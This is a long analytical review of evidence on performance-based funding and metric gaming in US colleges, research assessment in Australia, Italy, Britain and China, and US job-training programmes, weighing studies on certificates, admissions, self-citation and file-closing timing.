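
Performance funding is often a small share of what states spend on public colleges. States budgeted $6.1 billion for it in 2020, about 9 per cent of their general funds for public colleges, but half of the states with funded formulas tied less than 7 per cent to performance. Tennessee allocated 80 per cent of its college funding this way, Ohio allocated 80 per cent for universities and 100 per cent for community colleges, and North Dakota allocated all of it.

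States are still introducing new performance funding formulas. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2025 and budgeted $10 million for Penn State, Pittsburgh and Temple for 2026–27. The goals published by the Pennsylvania Department of Education put each graduation rate exactly five percentage points above that university's 2023–24 rate, so a university that did badly that year has an easier goal.

Oklahoma's new formula covers 5 per cent of state funding in its first year and is due to rise to 25 per cent. Colleges compete for the money within three groups, so one that improves can still lose if its rivals improve more. KGOU's *Oklahoma rolled out a competitive funding formula for higher ed* reports that 17 of the 27 institutions would have lost money this year without a one-year guarantee.

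### Difference-in-differences

States did not adopt performance funding at random, and the number of certificates was growing across the country anyway, by 151 per cent between 2000 and 2010. A rise after a state changed its formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula caused it. Most researchers use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at colleges under a new formula with the change at colleges in other states. If the first group goes from 100 certificates a year to 130, and the second goes from 100 to 120, the estimated effect of the formula is 10 certificates a year.

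The method assumes that both groups would have grown equally without the formula. Researchers can check whether they grew equally before it was introduced, but can't observe how the colleges under the formula would have grown without it. If a large employer opens a training centre in the same year, the estimate will include its effect.

Studies that pool many states can use a state that adopted performance funding early as the comparison for one that adopted it later. This comparison is misleading if the early state's formula is still changing its colleges' results. Econometricians worked out the consequences only around 2020, after most of the studies had appeared.

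### Certificates in Washington

In 2007, Washington's community and technical colleges began earning points each time a student reached a milestone, such as passing college mathematics, earning 15 credits or completing a qualification, and the state paid bonuses for gains in points. Hillman, Tandberg and Fryar (2015), in *Evaluating the Impacts of “New” Performance Funding in Higher Education*, compared these colleges with three groups of colleges in states without performance funding, using records from 2002 to 2012. The table gives the average change in Washington's awards per 100 full-time-equivalent students (two half-time students count as one) after 2007, relative to each group.

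| Award | Other western states | Similar colleges nationwide | Neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short certificates (under a year) | +2.40 | +1.52 | +0.17 |
| Long certificates (over a year) | −1.14 | −0.96 | −1.06 |
| Associate's degrees | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

Washington's colleges awarded an average of about eight short certificates per 100 students over the period, so the first two estimates in the top row are large. There was no average rise relative to neighbouring states, although a gap of 2.4 had opened by 2012. That group had only 18 colleges, so the comparison is imprecise, but it is a reason to doubt the claim by Hillman and colleagues that the result holds across comparison groups. The changes in associate's degrees and the average changes in the share of students who returned for a second year were indistinguishable from zero.

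Hillman and colleagues also found a rival explanation. Boeing opened a large training programme with 12-week courses at one of the colleges, Edmonds, where the number of certificates rose fivefold between 2007 and 2012. But one college out of 31 is unlikely to explain the whole result. If Edmonds had started from the state average of about 270 short certificates, its growth would have added roughly 0.9 per 100 students to the statewide average by 2012, while the estimates for that year were 5.8 compared with other western states and 4.2 compared with similar colleges.

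The response was surprisingly large, given that less than 1 per cent of the college system's budget depended on the points. But short certificates were easy to produce. Colleges could start new short programmes without the state board's approval, and some of the increase required no new teaching. The board reported in 2010 that colleges had become more careful to give certificates to students who had already earned them. Colleges had also begun to split long certificates into modules, so that a student could leave for a job with a short certificate and return later. Hillman and colleagues suspect that this is why the number of long certificates fell as the number of short ones rose.

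### Certificates in the national data

Li and Kennedy looked for the same pattern in 751 two-year colleges between 1990 and 2013. They found no significant change in certificates or degrees when they averaged over all formulas. They then sorted the formulas into four types, using a scheme from HCM Strategists, an organisation that advocated performance funding. The third type tied between 5 and 25 per cent of state money to performance, and the fourth tied at least 25 per cent for two years or more.

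Short certificates rose by 71 per cent under the third type and by 37 per cent under the fourth, while associate's degrees fell by 17.7 per cent under the fourth. Allowing for sampling error, the 71 per cent estimate is consistent with anything from a slight fall to a tripling, and the 37 per cent estimate with a rise of 5 to 80 per cent. The fall in degrees is better established, at between 11 and 24 per cent. But these figures must come from rather few states, since Li and Kennedy classed nearly all formulas from the 1990s and early 2000s as weak.

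Li and Kennedy's figures do not fit very well with the explanation they lean towards, that colleges swapped degrees for certificates to earn more money. At the average college, a 37 per cent increase in short certificates is about 52 more a year, while a 17.7 per cent drop in associate's degrees is about 95 fewer. If a certificate earns the college as much as a degree, the college loses money by the exchange.

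The timing is also odd, because degrees under the strongest formulas were already down by 16 per cent in the year of adoption, and the students graduating that year had enrolled well before. Li and Kennedy argue that colleges anticipate a formula and act early. That is possible, but such a sudden drop may also mean that colleges in these states were already following a different trend. Li and Kennedy tested for different trends before adoption across all formulas together, not for the strong ones separately.

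### Whether more certificates are a bad result

Short certificates seem to do little, on average, to help people get better jobs, so a state may gain little from awarding more of them. Li and Kennedy cite a study of Kentucky in which a short certificate raised earnings by 7 per cent for women and 5 per cent for men, while an associate's degree raised them by 56 per cent for women and 24 per cent for men. In North Carolina, people with short certificates earned less than people who had taken some courses and left without any qualification. There are exceptions, such as certificates in protective services in Washington, which raised men's wages by 22 per cent.

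The Washington board maintained that the growth was concentrated in fields that lead to better-paid work. Hillman and colleagues point out that certificates for nursing assistants, whose median wage was about $17,000 a year, grew the most, by 84 per cent.

Average wages do not show whether the additional certificates harmed students, because that depends on what the certificates replaced. A student is no worse off if she receives a certificate for courses she has already passed and would otherwise have left with nothing, but she may lose a good deal if she stops after half a year because a certificate is now available. Both probably happened in Washington. Associate's degrees did not decline, and by 2012 they had risen relative to two of the comparison groups, but there were fewer long certificates, which often raise wages. The state evidently saw a problem, because in December 2012 it stopped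 giving points for short certificates unless they led to better-paid jobs or a further qualification.

### Whether the incentives were too weak

Advocates of performance funding can reply that a college will not reorganise its teaching for 2 or 3 per cent of its state grant. If they are right, the lack of improvement in degrees shows only that most states have hardly tried the policy.

Ohio and Tennessee have tried performance funding on a large scale. *The Effect of Large-Scale Performance-Based Funding in Higher Education* (Ward and Ost, 2021) found no evidence that these two states' formulas improved important academic outcomes. It used difference-in-differences and a related method that builds a comparison from a weighted mixture of other states. *Evaluating the Impact of Performance Funding in Ohio and Tennessee* (Hillman, Fryar and Crespín-Trujillo, 2018) found no change in bachelor's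 degrees. It also concluded, in a passage quoted by Inside Higher Ed, that community colleges in both states produced significantly fewer associate's degrees than those in other performance-funding states. The only clear increase was in certificates in Tennessee.

This is strong evidence against the idea that larger sums are enough, but Ohio is a weaker test than it appears. For three years from 2011, its formula put only 5 to 10 per cent of community colleges' state money at stake, and the share did not reach 100 per cent until 2015. Until about then, Ohio also limited how much a college could lose. Tennessee is the better test because it moved to 80 per cent in 2010.

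The share of money in the formula can also overstate the incentive. If no college's results in a state change, each college gets the same grant as before, even if the whole grant depends on results. A college should respond to how much money one more graduate would bring in compared with what that graduate would cost to teach.

*Identifying the formulas.* Researchers disagree about which states had performance funding and when. Rosinger, Ortagus and colleagues reviewed more than 2,000 policy documents and compared the dates with those in four earlier histories of the policy. The four histories did not all agree on the dates for any state. Li and Kennedy, for example, date the policy to 2005 in Virginia and 2010 in Louisiana, while Rosinger and her colleagues conclude that neither state tied money to student outcomes until 2017. States also put no money into their university formulas in about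 a fifth of the years they had them. Counting those years as performance funding pulls estimates of its effect towards zero, so some of the null results may be too pessimistic.

Ortagus, Rosinger and colleagues (2021), in *A National Analysis of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding on Completion Outcomes*, used the corrected dates and measured the share of state money at stake instead of just whether a policy existed. They also ran checks designed for states that adopt performance funding at different times. At community colleges, formulas with more than 10 per cent at stake led to more associate's degrees for adult students but had no effect on the number for Black, Hispanic and Native American students. The effect for white students was zero or positive, depending on the time since adoption. Certificates rose only for adults, and only in the first year. These results differ from those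 of Li and Kennedy, who found a surge in certificates and a drop in degrees under strong formulas.

Colleges often awarded fewer certificates and associate's degrees where formulas put less than 10 per cent of funding at stake. A small reward for awarding qualifications seems unlikely to make colleges award fewer of them. More likely, states with weak formulas differed from the others in some way that the statistical controls missed, and the same could be true of states with strong formulas.

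*Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education* (Ortagus, Kelchen, Rosinger and Nicholas Voorhees, 2020) reviewed more than 50 studies and concluded that performance funding "typically yields modest or null effects," as quoted in *New study finds flaws in performance-based funding* by CAUT, the Canadian university teachers' association. *A Systematic Review of the Impact of Performance-Based Funding in the US* (Shin, Shim and colleagues, 2024) covered 36 articles and concluded that the policy had not improved completion or equity. It found somewhat better results at two-year colleges than at universities, and suggested there might be gains in states that kept a formula for more than seven years. Slow gains would make sense, because a bachelor's degree takes at least four years, but states may also be more likely to keep a formula when their results happen to be improving.

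### More degrees without higher graduation rates

At least one study of universities did find a link between performance funding and degrees awarded. In *Will the Tide Lift All Boats* (2020), Favero and Rutherford studied 520 public four-year institutions from 1993 to 2013. They separated formulas that paid a bonus on top of the normal grant from formulas that put part of the grant itself at risk. Formulas that put part of the grant at risk were associated with 0.38 more degrees a year per 100 students, compared with an average of about 23, but not with a significant change in the graduation rate or in the share of students who returned for a second year.

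A rise of 0.38 is about 1.7 per cent. If the graduation rate had risen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 45 per cent to about 45.8. Favero and Rutherford estimate a fall of 0.1 points, with a margin of error that extends to a rise of 0.6, so a matching gain looks unlikely.

The two measures cover different students, however. The graduation rate is the share of first-time students entering full-time who finish within six years, while the count of degrees also includes part-time and transfer students. A university could raise the count without changing the rate by helping more transfer students finish, which is a real gain for the state. It could also do so by recruiting transfer students who were already close to finishing, which may only move graduates from one university's total to another's. Degrees per 100 students can also rise because enrolment falls.

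Favero and Rutherford expected performance funding to widen the gaps between institutions, because universities with good results get more money to improve further. The evidence was mixed. Under formulas that put the normal grant at risk, the spread in degrees per student within a state grew, but the spread in graduation rates shrank. Later evidence on funding is clearer. *The Unequal Impacts of Performance-Based Funding on Institutional Resources in Higher Education* reports that formulas with large sums at stake reduced state funding for historically Black universities and universities with an above-average share of minority students.

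### Admissions and equity premiums

A university with a fixed number of places can produce more graduates without improving its teaching by admitting applicants who are more likely to graduate. This is creaming, which the employment office in Campbell's example also practised. Community colleges generally admit everyone who applies, so the effect should appear mainly at four-year institutions.

In Indiana, performance funding apparently led public universities to change whom they admitted. *An Examination of the (Un)Intended Consequences of Performance Funding in Higher Education* (2017), by Mark Umbricht, Frank Fernandez and Justin Ortagus, found that the universities became more selective and enrolled fewer minority students, without awarding more bachelor's degrees. Chris Birdsall's *Performance Management in Public Higher Education* (2018) reports the same changes in selectivity and enrolment.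 The two studies are not independent tests, because they cover the same state over much the same years, and any other change at Indiana's universities at the time would affect both.

In a national study, *Completion at the Expense of Access?* (2020), Denisa Gándara and Amanda Rutherford found that public universities under performance funding became more selective and enrolled fewer Black and Latino students and fewer students whose parents had not been to college. The number of low-income students did not change. Other national results partly disagree. According to a research review by Rosinger, Shamekhi and colleagues, *Performance Funding for Higher Education* (2021), Kelchen found in 2018 that performance funding in general had no effect on minority or low-income enrolment at universities, and a year later he found the same for community colleges. An earlier paper by Kelchen and Luke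 Stedrak found that colleges under performance funding received less revenue from Pell grants, the federal grants for low-income students, which suggests they enrolled fewer such students.

Many states try to prevent creaming with an equity premium, which is extra money for enrolling or graduating students from groups that are less likely to finish. By 2020, 20 of the 22 funded formulas for universities included one, most often for low-income students. To remove the incentive for creaming, the premium must be large enough to offset these students' lower chance of graduating. If two applicants cost the same to teach, but one has an 80 per cent chance of graduating and the other a 50 per cent chance, the university does better financially by admitting the first unless the second would bring in at least 60 per cent more on graduating.

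Two 2018 studies of public four-year institutions reached contradictory results on whether premiums work. In the earlier one, Gándara and Rutherford found that Black enrolment fell and that Latino and low-income enrolment rose. Kelchen found that premiums raised the enrolment of Black students but not that of other minority or low-income students. The studies may have differed in which states they counted as having premiums and when, because the dates were unreliable.

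Ortagus and colleagues found that a premium for adult students led community colleges to award adults more associate's degrees, but not more certificates. Premiums for minority students had no effect on completions of any qualification at either kind of institution. An adult premium may work better because colleges can respond with evening classes or shorter timetables, though the study did not test this.

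Tennessee and Ohio both had large sums at stake and also offered premiums. *Incentivizing Equity* (2020) reports no evidence that their formulas narrowed racial gaps in completion. The researchers' article in The Conversation, *Racial gaps in college graduation widened under funding model*, reports that Tennessee's policy increased the number of associate's degrees earned by white and Asian students but not by Black, Hispanic and Native American students.

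Ortagus and colleagues found something similar at universities across the country where more than 10 per cent of the money depended on performance. White students earned more bachelor's degrees from the third year after adoption, while minority students earned fewer in the fourth and fifth. A delay of four or five years would be expected if universities had started turning minority applicants away when the formula came in, because those applicants would have graduated around then. Less support for minority students already enrolled could also lower their degree numbers, though probably somewhat sooner.

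### What college staff reported and what they feared

Enrolment and degree records do not show why a college changed, so Kevin Dougherty and colleagues interviewed state officials and staff at 18 colleges and universities in Indiana, Ohio and Tennessee. They used the interviews in *Implementing Performance Funding in Three Leading States* (2014) and drew on this work again in *Looking Inside the Black Box* (2016). The unwelcome effects staff mentioned most often were tighter admissions and weaker academic standards. Some also mentioned advising students towards easier programmes.

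Some of these answers described things that staff had seen happen, and others described things they expected. The first kind is more reliable because others can check it, as when an admissions director says that her university raised its entry requirements after the formula changed. A lecturer who says that there will be pressure to pass weak students is making a forecast, which may reflect a dislike of the policy for other reasons. Oklahoma's colleges are now at the forecasting stage, though the president of one small university told KGOU that it was already building up its cash reserves to prepare for cuts that had not yet come.

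The interviews and enrolment figures on admissions support each other, at least in Indiana. But Rosinger, Shamekhi and colleagues take the interview research as evidence only that administrators face incentives to become more selective, not that they have done so.

There is less evidence that colleges steered students towards easier programmes. The rise in short certificates in Washington would be consistent with steering, but the state board described better record-keeping and the splitting of long courses, not a change in the advice students received. Li and Kennedy write only that advisers may be tempted to move students into shorter programmes.

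Standards are the hardest to check because no outside test measures what college graduates know, as NAEP does for school students. A college that passed weaker students would award more degrees and so look successful in all of these comparisons. Most studies found no noticeable rise in the number of degrees, which is some evidence that colleges did not widely make them easier to get. A small rise such as the one Favero and Rutherford found could still come partly from easier marking, although that should have raised the graduation rate as well.

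## Studies of research assessment by publications and citations

There is no outside test of research quality either, so a government that wants to pay universities for good research has to ask other researchers to judge it or find something to count. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, attributes the growth of counting partly to the strain on peer review. Senior scientists already spend much of their time judging articles, grant applications and candidates for promotion, and counting takes less of their time.

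A count of papers measures how much researchers publish. Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, come closer to measuring quality, because a scientist who uses a colleague's result is supposed to credit it. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) contrasts this view with a more sceptical one, in which researchers also cite for rhetorical effect. Many individual motives for citing should cancel out across a whole country, unless a reward gives all researchers the same motive.

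Jongbloed and de Gayardon (2023), in *Does Performance-Based Funding Work?*, found that 21 of 29 European higher education systems based part of universities' core funding on results in 2021. They found that the most common research indicators were competitive grants won and doctorates awarded, not papers. They also report that these systems have worked quite well, but that there is little evidence of what the funding itself caused.

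### Australia's publication count

Australia added publications to its research funding formula in 1995. The formula distributed about 5 per cent of universities' block grants, and in 1996 its main scheme gave publications a weight of 12.5 per cent, so they determined well under 1 per cent of the grant. The sum per paper was easier to notice, and it rose from A$761 in 1996 to A$3,307 in 2002, with a book counting as five papers. Many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it, according to Butler's *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003).

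An article in *Nature* earned no more than one in an obscure journal if both were peer reviewed, so Butler expected the extra papers to appear mostly where it was easiest to publish. She sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of scientific papers, into quarters by how often other papers cited their articles. Universities began reporting their publications in 1993, and she tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter over five-year windows from 1981–85 to 1996–2000.

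| Journals, by citation rate | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Butler checked several other explanations. Colleges that had recently become universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Nearly every field of university research showed the change, but there was no similar change in the national research organisation CSIRO, the hospitals or the government laboratories, which were not subject to the formula. This is fairly good evidence that the formula, or the wider pressure to publish that came with it, raised output most in little-cited journals. The other sectors are an imperfect comparison, since a hospital doesn't hire or promote people as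 a university does.

Her separate claim about impact is harder to defend. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that Australia fell from sixth to tenth of 11 countries in citation impact between 1988 and 1993. She argued that it continued to decline because its articles appeared in lower-impact journals. But most of the fall she reported came before universities had submitted any papers under the new system. According to *The performance of Australian science*, Lab Online's summary of an earlier report of hers, citations rose in line with publications in the 1990s but did not recover the ground lost in the late 1980s. If so, the formula cannot have started the decline, though it may have prevented a recovery.

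Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated Butler's analysis with longer time series. They found that Australia had increased both its share of the world's papers and the quality of its research, measured by citations, and that the decline she had reported was hard to find even in a reconstruction of her data. They concluded that if paying for output affects quality, the effect is positive.

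Some of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. Suppose Australia starts with 100 papers, 25 in each quarter, and papers in the four quarters get 8, 5, 3 and 1 citations each. If the papers in each quarter grow by the percentages in the table's last column, total citations rise by a third, from 425 to about 566, while the average per paper falls from 4.25 to about 3.8. An analyst using the total could truthfully report more impact, and one using the average could report less. This difference in measures does not settle the dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that the average had also gone up.

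The longer series also has a drawback, because the further it runs past 1995, the more it reflects changes other than the formula, including Australia's national assessment of research quality, which had its first full round in 2010. Butler's comparisons with the earlier trend and with sectors outside the formula are better suited to isolating the formula's effect, but she applied them to the number of papers and where they appeared, not to how often they were cited.

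According to *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019), Butler replied that a paper in a low-impact journal is not necessarily poor research. She also pointed out that Australians had published more in high-impact journals too, though that growth was slower. Both points are fair, and they weaken the original warning. Diana Hicks, a specialist in research evaluation, titled her response to the dispute *What year?*, which summarizes the difficulty well. Years later, *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, an introduction to a set of articles on science policy, still said that convincing evidence of causal links was scarce.

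Norway offers a partial test because its formula also counts publications but pays more for those in a higher tier of outlets. *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, cites a comparison by Jesper Schneider, Kaare Aagaard and Carter Bloch that found neither falling impact nor a shift to lesser journals in Norway. In *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017), van den Besselaar and Sandström object that the comparison's own evidence contradicts its conclusion. If impact did not fall in Australia either, Norway's tiers cannot explain a difference in impact between the two countries, so the comparison would not show that Australia's mistake was to pay the same amount for every publication.

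In June 1999 the Australian government proposed dropping publications from the funding formula because counting them had probably increased their volume at the expense of quality. The universities' joint committee argued for keeping them, and the government gave way. Many universities had a good deal to lose, because over half were receiving more than the notional 10 per cent of their main research allocation through publications, and one was receiving over 40 per cent. The government removed the publication count from its research block grants in 2017.

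### Promotion thresholds in Italy

Citations could serve as a rough audit measure in Australia because the funding formula did not pay for them. In Italy, careers came to depend on them after a 2010 law introduced a national accreditation, now required of anyone applying to be an associate or full professor. In the sciences, medicine and engineering, the national evaluation agency set thresholds for journal articles, citations and the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. In the first round, in 2012, candidates generally had to beat the median of those already holding the rank on two of the three measures. Candidates' citations of their own papers counted toward these thresholds.

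Researchers could therefore help themselves by citing their own work, or help one another by trading citations. Trading is hard to detect, since nobody's self-citation rate looks unusual. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for both at the level of the country with an indicator they called inwardness:

I = 100 × S / C

A country's inwardness is the share of citations to its papers that come from papers sharing at least one country with the paper they cite. In a comparison of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, from 2000 to 2016, Italy's inwardness rose more than the other countries' after the new rules and became the highest in the group. Baccini and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that Italian scientists in most fields were using citations strategically.

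The ratio can rise for other reasons. A country with 200 internal citations out of 1,000 has an inwardness of 20. Adding 50 internal citations raises it to about 24, but losing 200 foreign ones raises it to 25 without any gaming. International collaboration can also raise the ratio, because an American citation to a joint Italian and American paper counts as internal for Italy. This is unlikely to explain why Italy ranked first, since it had the lowest rate of collaboration in the group. Abramo and colleagues add that the indicator covers humanities researchers and researchers outside universities, who had little or no reason to respond to the citation thresholds.

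Studying the records of individual professors avoids most of these problems. Marco Seeber and colleagues followed 866 professors in four fields from 2002 to 2014, using applied economics as a control. Abramo and colleagues report that self-citation rose significantly after the reform among those with the most to gain, namely assistant professors, associate professors and people with relatively few citations.

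Abramo and colleagues then studied 15,037 professors in the sciences and related fields. The professors' self-citations rose by about 15 per cent, from 1.74 per paper in 2008–12 to 2.00 in 2013–17. By the second period they also had more earlier papers of their own to cite. After adjusting for this, co-authors and specialisation, Abramo and colleagues estimated the increase at 9.5 per cent. The increase appeared in every discipline and rank, and its size varied with how much a professor still stood to gain from accreditation. There were very few extreme cases.

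The study has no foreign comparison group, so part of the 9.5 per cent could belong to a wider trend, though the link with incentives makes such a trend unlikely to explain all of it. Abramo and colleagues allow that researchers who knew that citations counted may have become more careful to credit relevant work of their own that they would once have left out. That would not be gaming, as padding papers with unnecessary self-citations would be, but the count of self-citations would be the same in either case.

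Researchers disagree about how to count self-citations. Many studies include any citation between two papers that share an author, whoever that author is. Abramo and colleagues describe an Italian researcher with an apparent self-citation rate of 92 per cent in one year. When they checked by hand, her own rate was below 25 per cent, and most of her papers had a far more prolific co-author who self-cited heavily.

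D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, dispute that Italy has a self-citation problem. They examined about 2,000 Italians on a list of the world's 100,000 most cited scientists and found that their self-citation was in line with other countries. But scientists on such a list are mostly far above a threshold set at the median, so they had the least reason to cite themselves more to reach it. D'Antuono and Ciavarella suggest excluding self-citations from future evaluations because of the noise that young researchers introduce, which fits Seeber's results fairly well.

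Writing in Times Higher Education, Baccini and colleagues call the sharp rise in Italian citation impact "in essence, a mirage". Individual self-citation seems too small to justify that description. In Norwegian data cited by Abramo and colleagues, self-citations made up 11 per cent of all citations. If Italy is similar, a 9.5 per cent increase in self-citations would add about 1 per cent to the total. The same Norwegian research found that each self-citation brings in about three citations from others within five years, which would raise the figure to about 4 per cent. Any larger effect would have to come from researchers trading citations, and the only evidence for that is the national ratio. Excluding self-citations from the thresholds would not stop such trading.

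### Who counts as a researcher in Britain

Britain assesses university research more by judgement than by counting. Since 1986, panels of academics have graded it every few years, and funding depends on the grades and the number of researchers submitted. Henk Moed found in 2008 that British scientists wrote substantially more articles before the 1992 exercise, which asked for publication totals. When the emphasis moved to quality in 1996, more papers appeared in journals with a higher citation impact. *A national-scale cross-time analysis of university research performance* (2018) also describes this shift.

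Up to and including the 2014 exercise, universities chose which academics to submit, normally with four pieces of work each. Suppose a department has 15 people whose work averages 3.2 on the four-point scale and five whose work averages 2.0. If it submits everyone, its average is 2.9. If it leaves out the five, its average is 3.2 and it rises in the league tables, although nobody's research has improved. This is reclassification, much like keeping a weak pupil out of a test. In England only the two highest grades earned money, so leaving out the five might cost the department little funding.

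The fixed date also affected when work came out. Times Higher Education's *Do REF cycles really encourage 'poorer quality research'?* quotes an analysis of arts and humanities work submitted in 2014. About 25 per cent of it dated from the last year of the period and about 10 per cent from the first, compared with about 17 per cent a year if it had been spread evenly over the six years. Some authors may have hurried to finish, but universities may also have preferred to submit recent work.

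In 2016 a government-commissioned review by the economist Nicholas Stern proposed that universities submit all their research-active staff, with fewer pieces of work per person and more freedom to choose whose work to include. The 2021 rules largely followed this proposal, requiring universities to submit everyone with "significant responsibility for research" and an average of 2.5 pieces of work per full-time post, with at least one from each person. According to the official results, the number of staff submitted rose 46 per cent, from 52,061 full-time equivalents in 2014 to 76,132 in 2021.

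That fix made the employment contract more important, since people employed only to teach did not count. Before the census date in July 2020, some universities moved staff with weak research records to teaching-only contracts. Figures from the Higher Education Statistics Agency show such contracts growing from about a quarter of academic posts in the mid-2010s to nearly a third by 2019–20. Much of that growth probably had other causes, since student numbers were rising and most teaching-only staff are part-time. The totals do not distinguish a lecturer whose contract changed from someone newly hired to teach, so they give only a loose upper limit on how many contracts were changed to game the assessment.

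The share of work given the top grade rose from 30 per cent in 2014 to 41 per cent in 2021, even though universities could no longer leave out so many people. British research may have improved, but departments also submitted fewer pieces per post, about 2.4 compared with 3.7 in 2014, and could choose the best from a larger pool. The change in rules makes the two results hard to compare.

In 2023, the funding bodies decided that the next exercise, due in 2029, would no longer tie submitted work to named individuals. Staff records averaged over two years determine a department's size and therefore how much work it submits. The university chooses the work, with no minimum per person. Averaging makes a last-minute change of contract less useful, but staff without significant responsibility for research still fall outside the count that brings in money. The 2023 plan also allowed a university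 to submit work by people outside that count. The funding bodies paused preparations in September 2025 to review the plan, and resumed in December with less weight on research culture and environment.

### Cash for papers in China

Chinese universities went further than Australia's formula and paid authors directly. For *Publish or impoverish* (2017), Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu collected the bonus rules of 100 universities and found that the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* had reached nearly $44,000 by 2016. Papers in less prestigious journals earned far less. Unlike in Australia, the reward depended on the journal, but the journal is a proxy for the paper's quality, and authors could also try to use fraud to get published in it.

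In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop rewarding papers for being in the Science Citation Index and using the number of such papers as a direct basis for appointments and promotion. Evaluators were to read a few representative works instead. The science ministry added a quota under which at least a third of the representative papers should in principle come from Chinese journals. The effect of the instruction is hard to judge. China's output of indexed papers has continued to grow, but so has research spending, and the instruction reached every university just as the pandemic began. Researchers could learn more by comparing universities that had paid large bonuses with those that had paid little, though a university that stops paying cash can still favour the same papers in promotions.

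## Histories of measures that were redefined

The rules of a measure in real use seldom stay the same for long, whereas trial organisers usually keep theirs fixed. Laws, guidance letters and official statistics record what changed and when, so they often show whether gaming came before a new rule and what people did after it. They are much weaker evidence of why officials changed the rule.

### Job training in the United States

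The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for poor Americans at more than 620 local centres. The centres decided whom to admit and how to train them, and centres that did well on the Department of Labor's measures received modest budget increases. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) traces the department's revisions of these measures over about 20 years.

The training was meant to raise trainees' earnings above what they would otherwise have been, an unusually clear goal for a public programme. Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the training, so the department counted how many trainees had a job on the day the centre closed their files. This gave centres credit for jobs that people would have found anyway. Trainees also often moved in and out of work, so the count depended heavily on which day was chosen.

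The training centre chose the day a trainee's enrolment ended. Training of this kind has no natural end, because a caseworker may offer another course if the first does not lead to a job, and the department wanted to leave caseworkers that freedom. The department had tried out the measures, with no money attached, in the last years of an earlier training programme. Centres had apparently kept unemployed trainees enrolled to avoid reporting them as failures, and the department found some people still listed two or three years after their last contact with a centre.

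Under the new programme, centres therefore had to close the file of anyone who had received no services for 90 days. This ended the indefinite delays, but centres could still choose when to close a file within the 90 days. They typically closed it at once if the trainee had a job when training ended, and otherwise waited until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke calculate that employment rates would have been 20 per cent lower on average if centres had been required to report on the day training ended. A centre with a rate of 60 per cent, for example, would have reported 48 per cent.

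At the end of the financial year, centres tended to close the files of their unemployed trainees when they were far above or far below the standard, and to hold those files open when they were just above it. A wish to go on helping the trainees can hardly explain this pattern, but it fits the incentive the award created. Suppose a centre needs a rate of 64 per cent to win an award. It has closed 100 files this year, and ten more trainees have finished without finding work. If 65 of the 100 had jobs, closing the other ten files would lower the rate to 59 per cent and lose the award, so the centre does better to hold them until next year. If 75 had jobs, the rate would still be 68 per cent, and if only 50 had jobs, the award is lost anyway. In either case, the centre does better to close the ten files now so that they don't lower next year's rate.

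Courty and Marschke also found that the centres that relied most on timing produced the smallest gains in earnings per trainee. They infer that monitoring the files took resources away from training. This is plausible but uncertain, because a badly run centre might both train people poorly and rely more on timing.

In 1990 the department began measuring trainees' work and pay over the three months after their file closed, instead of on the day it closed. Congressional investigators had reported that the old measures seemed to push centres towards quick job placement with no lasting effect on skills. Early in 1994, Courty and Marschke asked managers at 16 centres how they had responded to the change, and 13 centres took part. Nine of the eleven managers who answered this part of the survey said that staff had begun monitoring people after their file closed, up to the follow-up date.

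One centre rang its former trainees in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Another offered childcare, transport and clothing allowances to those in work, and withdrew this support after week 13. Some staff pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All the managers said they offered no more counselling or job-search help after that point and did not contact the person again.

Some of this help may have done lasting good. A woman who keeps her first job for three months because a centre pays for childcare may well keep it for a year. But a caseworker who was thinking only of her would have no reason to end the help in the same week for everyone. The managers answered from memory several years after the change, so the survey is better evidence of which kinds of response occurred than of how common they were.

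In 1990 the department dropped another measure, which divided a centre's spending by the number of its trainees who had jobs when their files closed. Since budgets were fixed, a centre could improve this figure only by getting more people into jobs by that day, which added to the pressure to place people quickly. The official notice said cost standards had had the "unintended effect of constraining the provision of longer-term training programs".

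In 2000, the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 extended the follow-up to six months, added surveys of trainees and employers, and compared trainees' earnings before and after the programme. The comparison should discourage creaming, because a person who already earned well has less room to improve. But it can overstate the programme's effect, because people tend to enter training just after their earnings have dropped, and those earnings would often have recovered somewhat without help.

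The present law, passed in 2014, still treats people as having left after 90 days without services. But it counts their exit from the date of their last service, and checks whether they are employed in the second and fourth quarters after that. A centre therefore gains much less by waiting.

### Learning which measures people can game

Marschke and Courty (2002) modeled this sequence in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*. The principal chooses a measure without knowing how easily agents can game it. Agents find out through their daily work, but the principal finds out only by watching them. The principal then revises the measure, and the process may start again. Baker showed that the principal cannot avoid this by relying on past correlation between the measure and the goal.

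The model predicts that attaching a reward to a measure will change its correlation with the goal. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, tested this by comparing the correlation before and after the reward was introduced, treating a fall as a sign of gaming. They reported evidence of such a fall in a public organisation. The later published version, *A general test for distortions in performance measures*, concludes more mildly that the measures were distorted.

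The milder wording is easier to defend, because a correlation can also fall when agents do useful work in the wrong proportions. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, explain how covariance can help distinguish this from gaming. Like correlation, covariance describes how far two quantities move together, but it does not adjust for how much each varies. In Courty and Marschke's model, a fall in the covariance indicates gaming if rewards have not become weaker overall.

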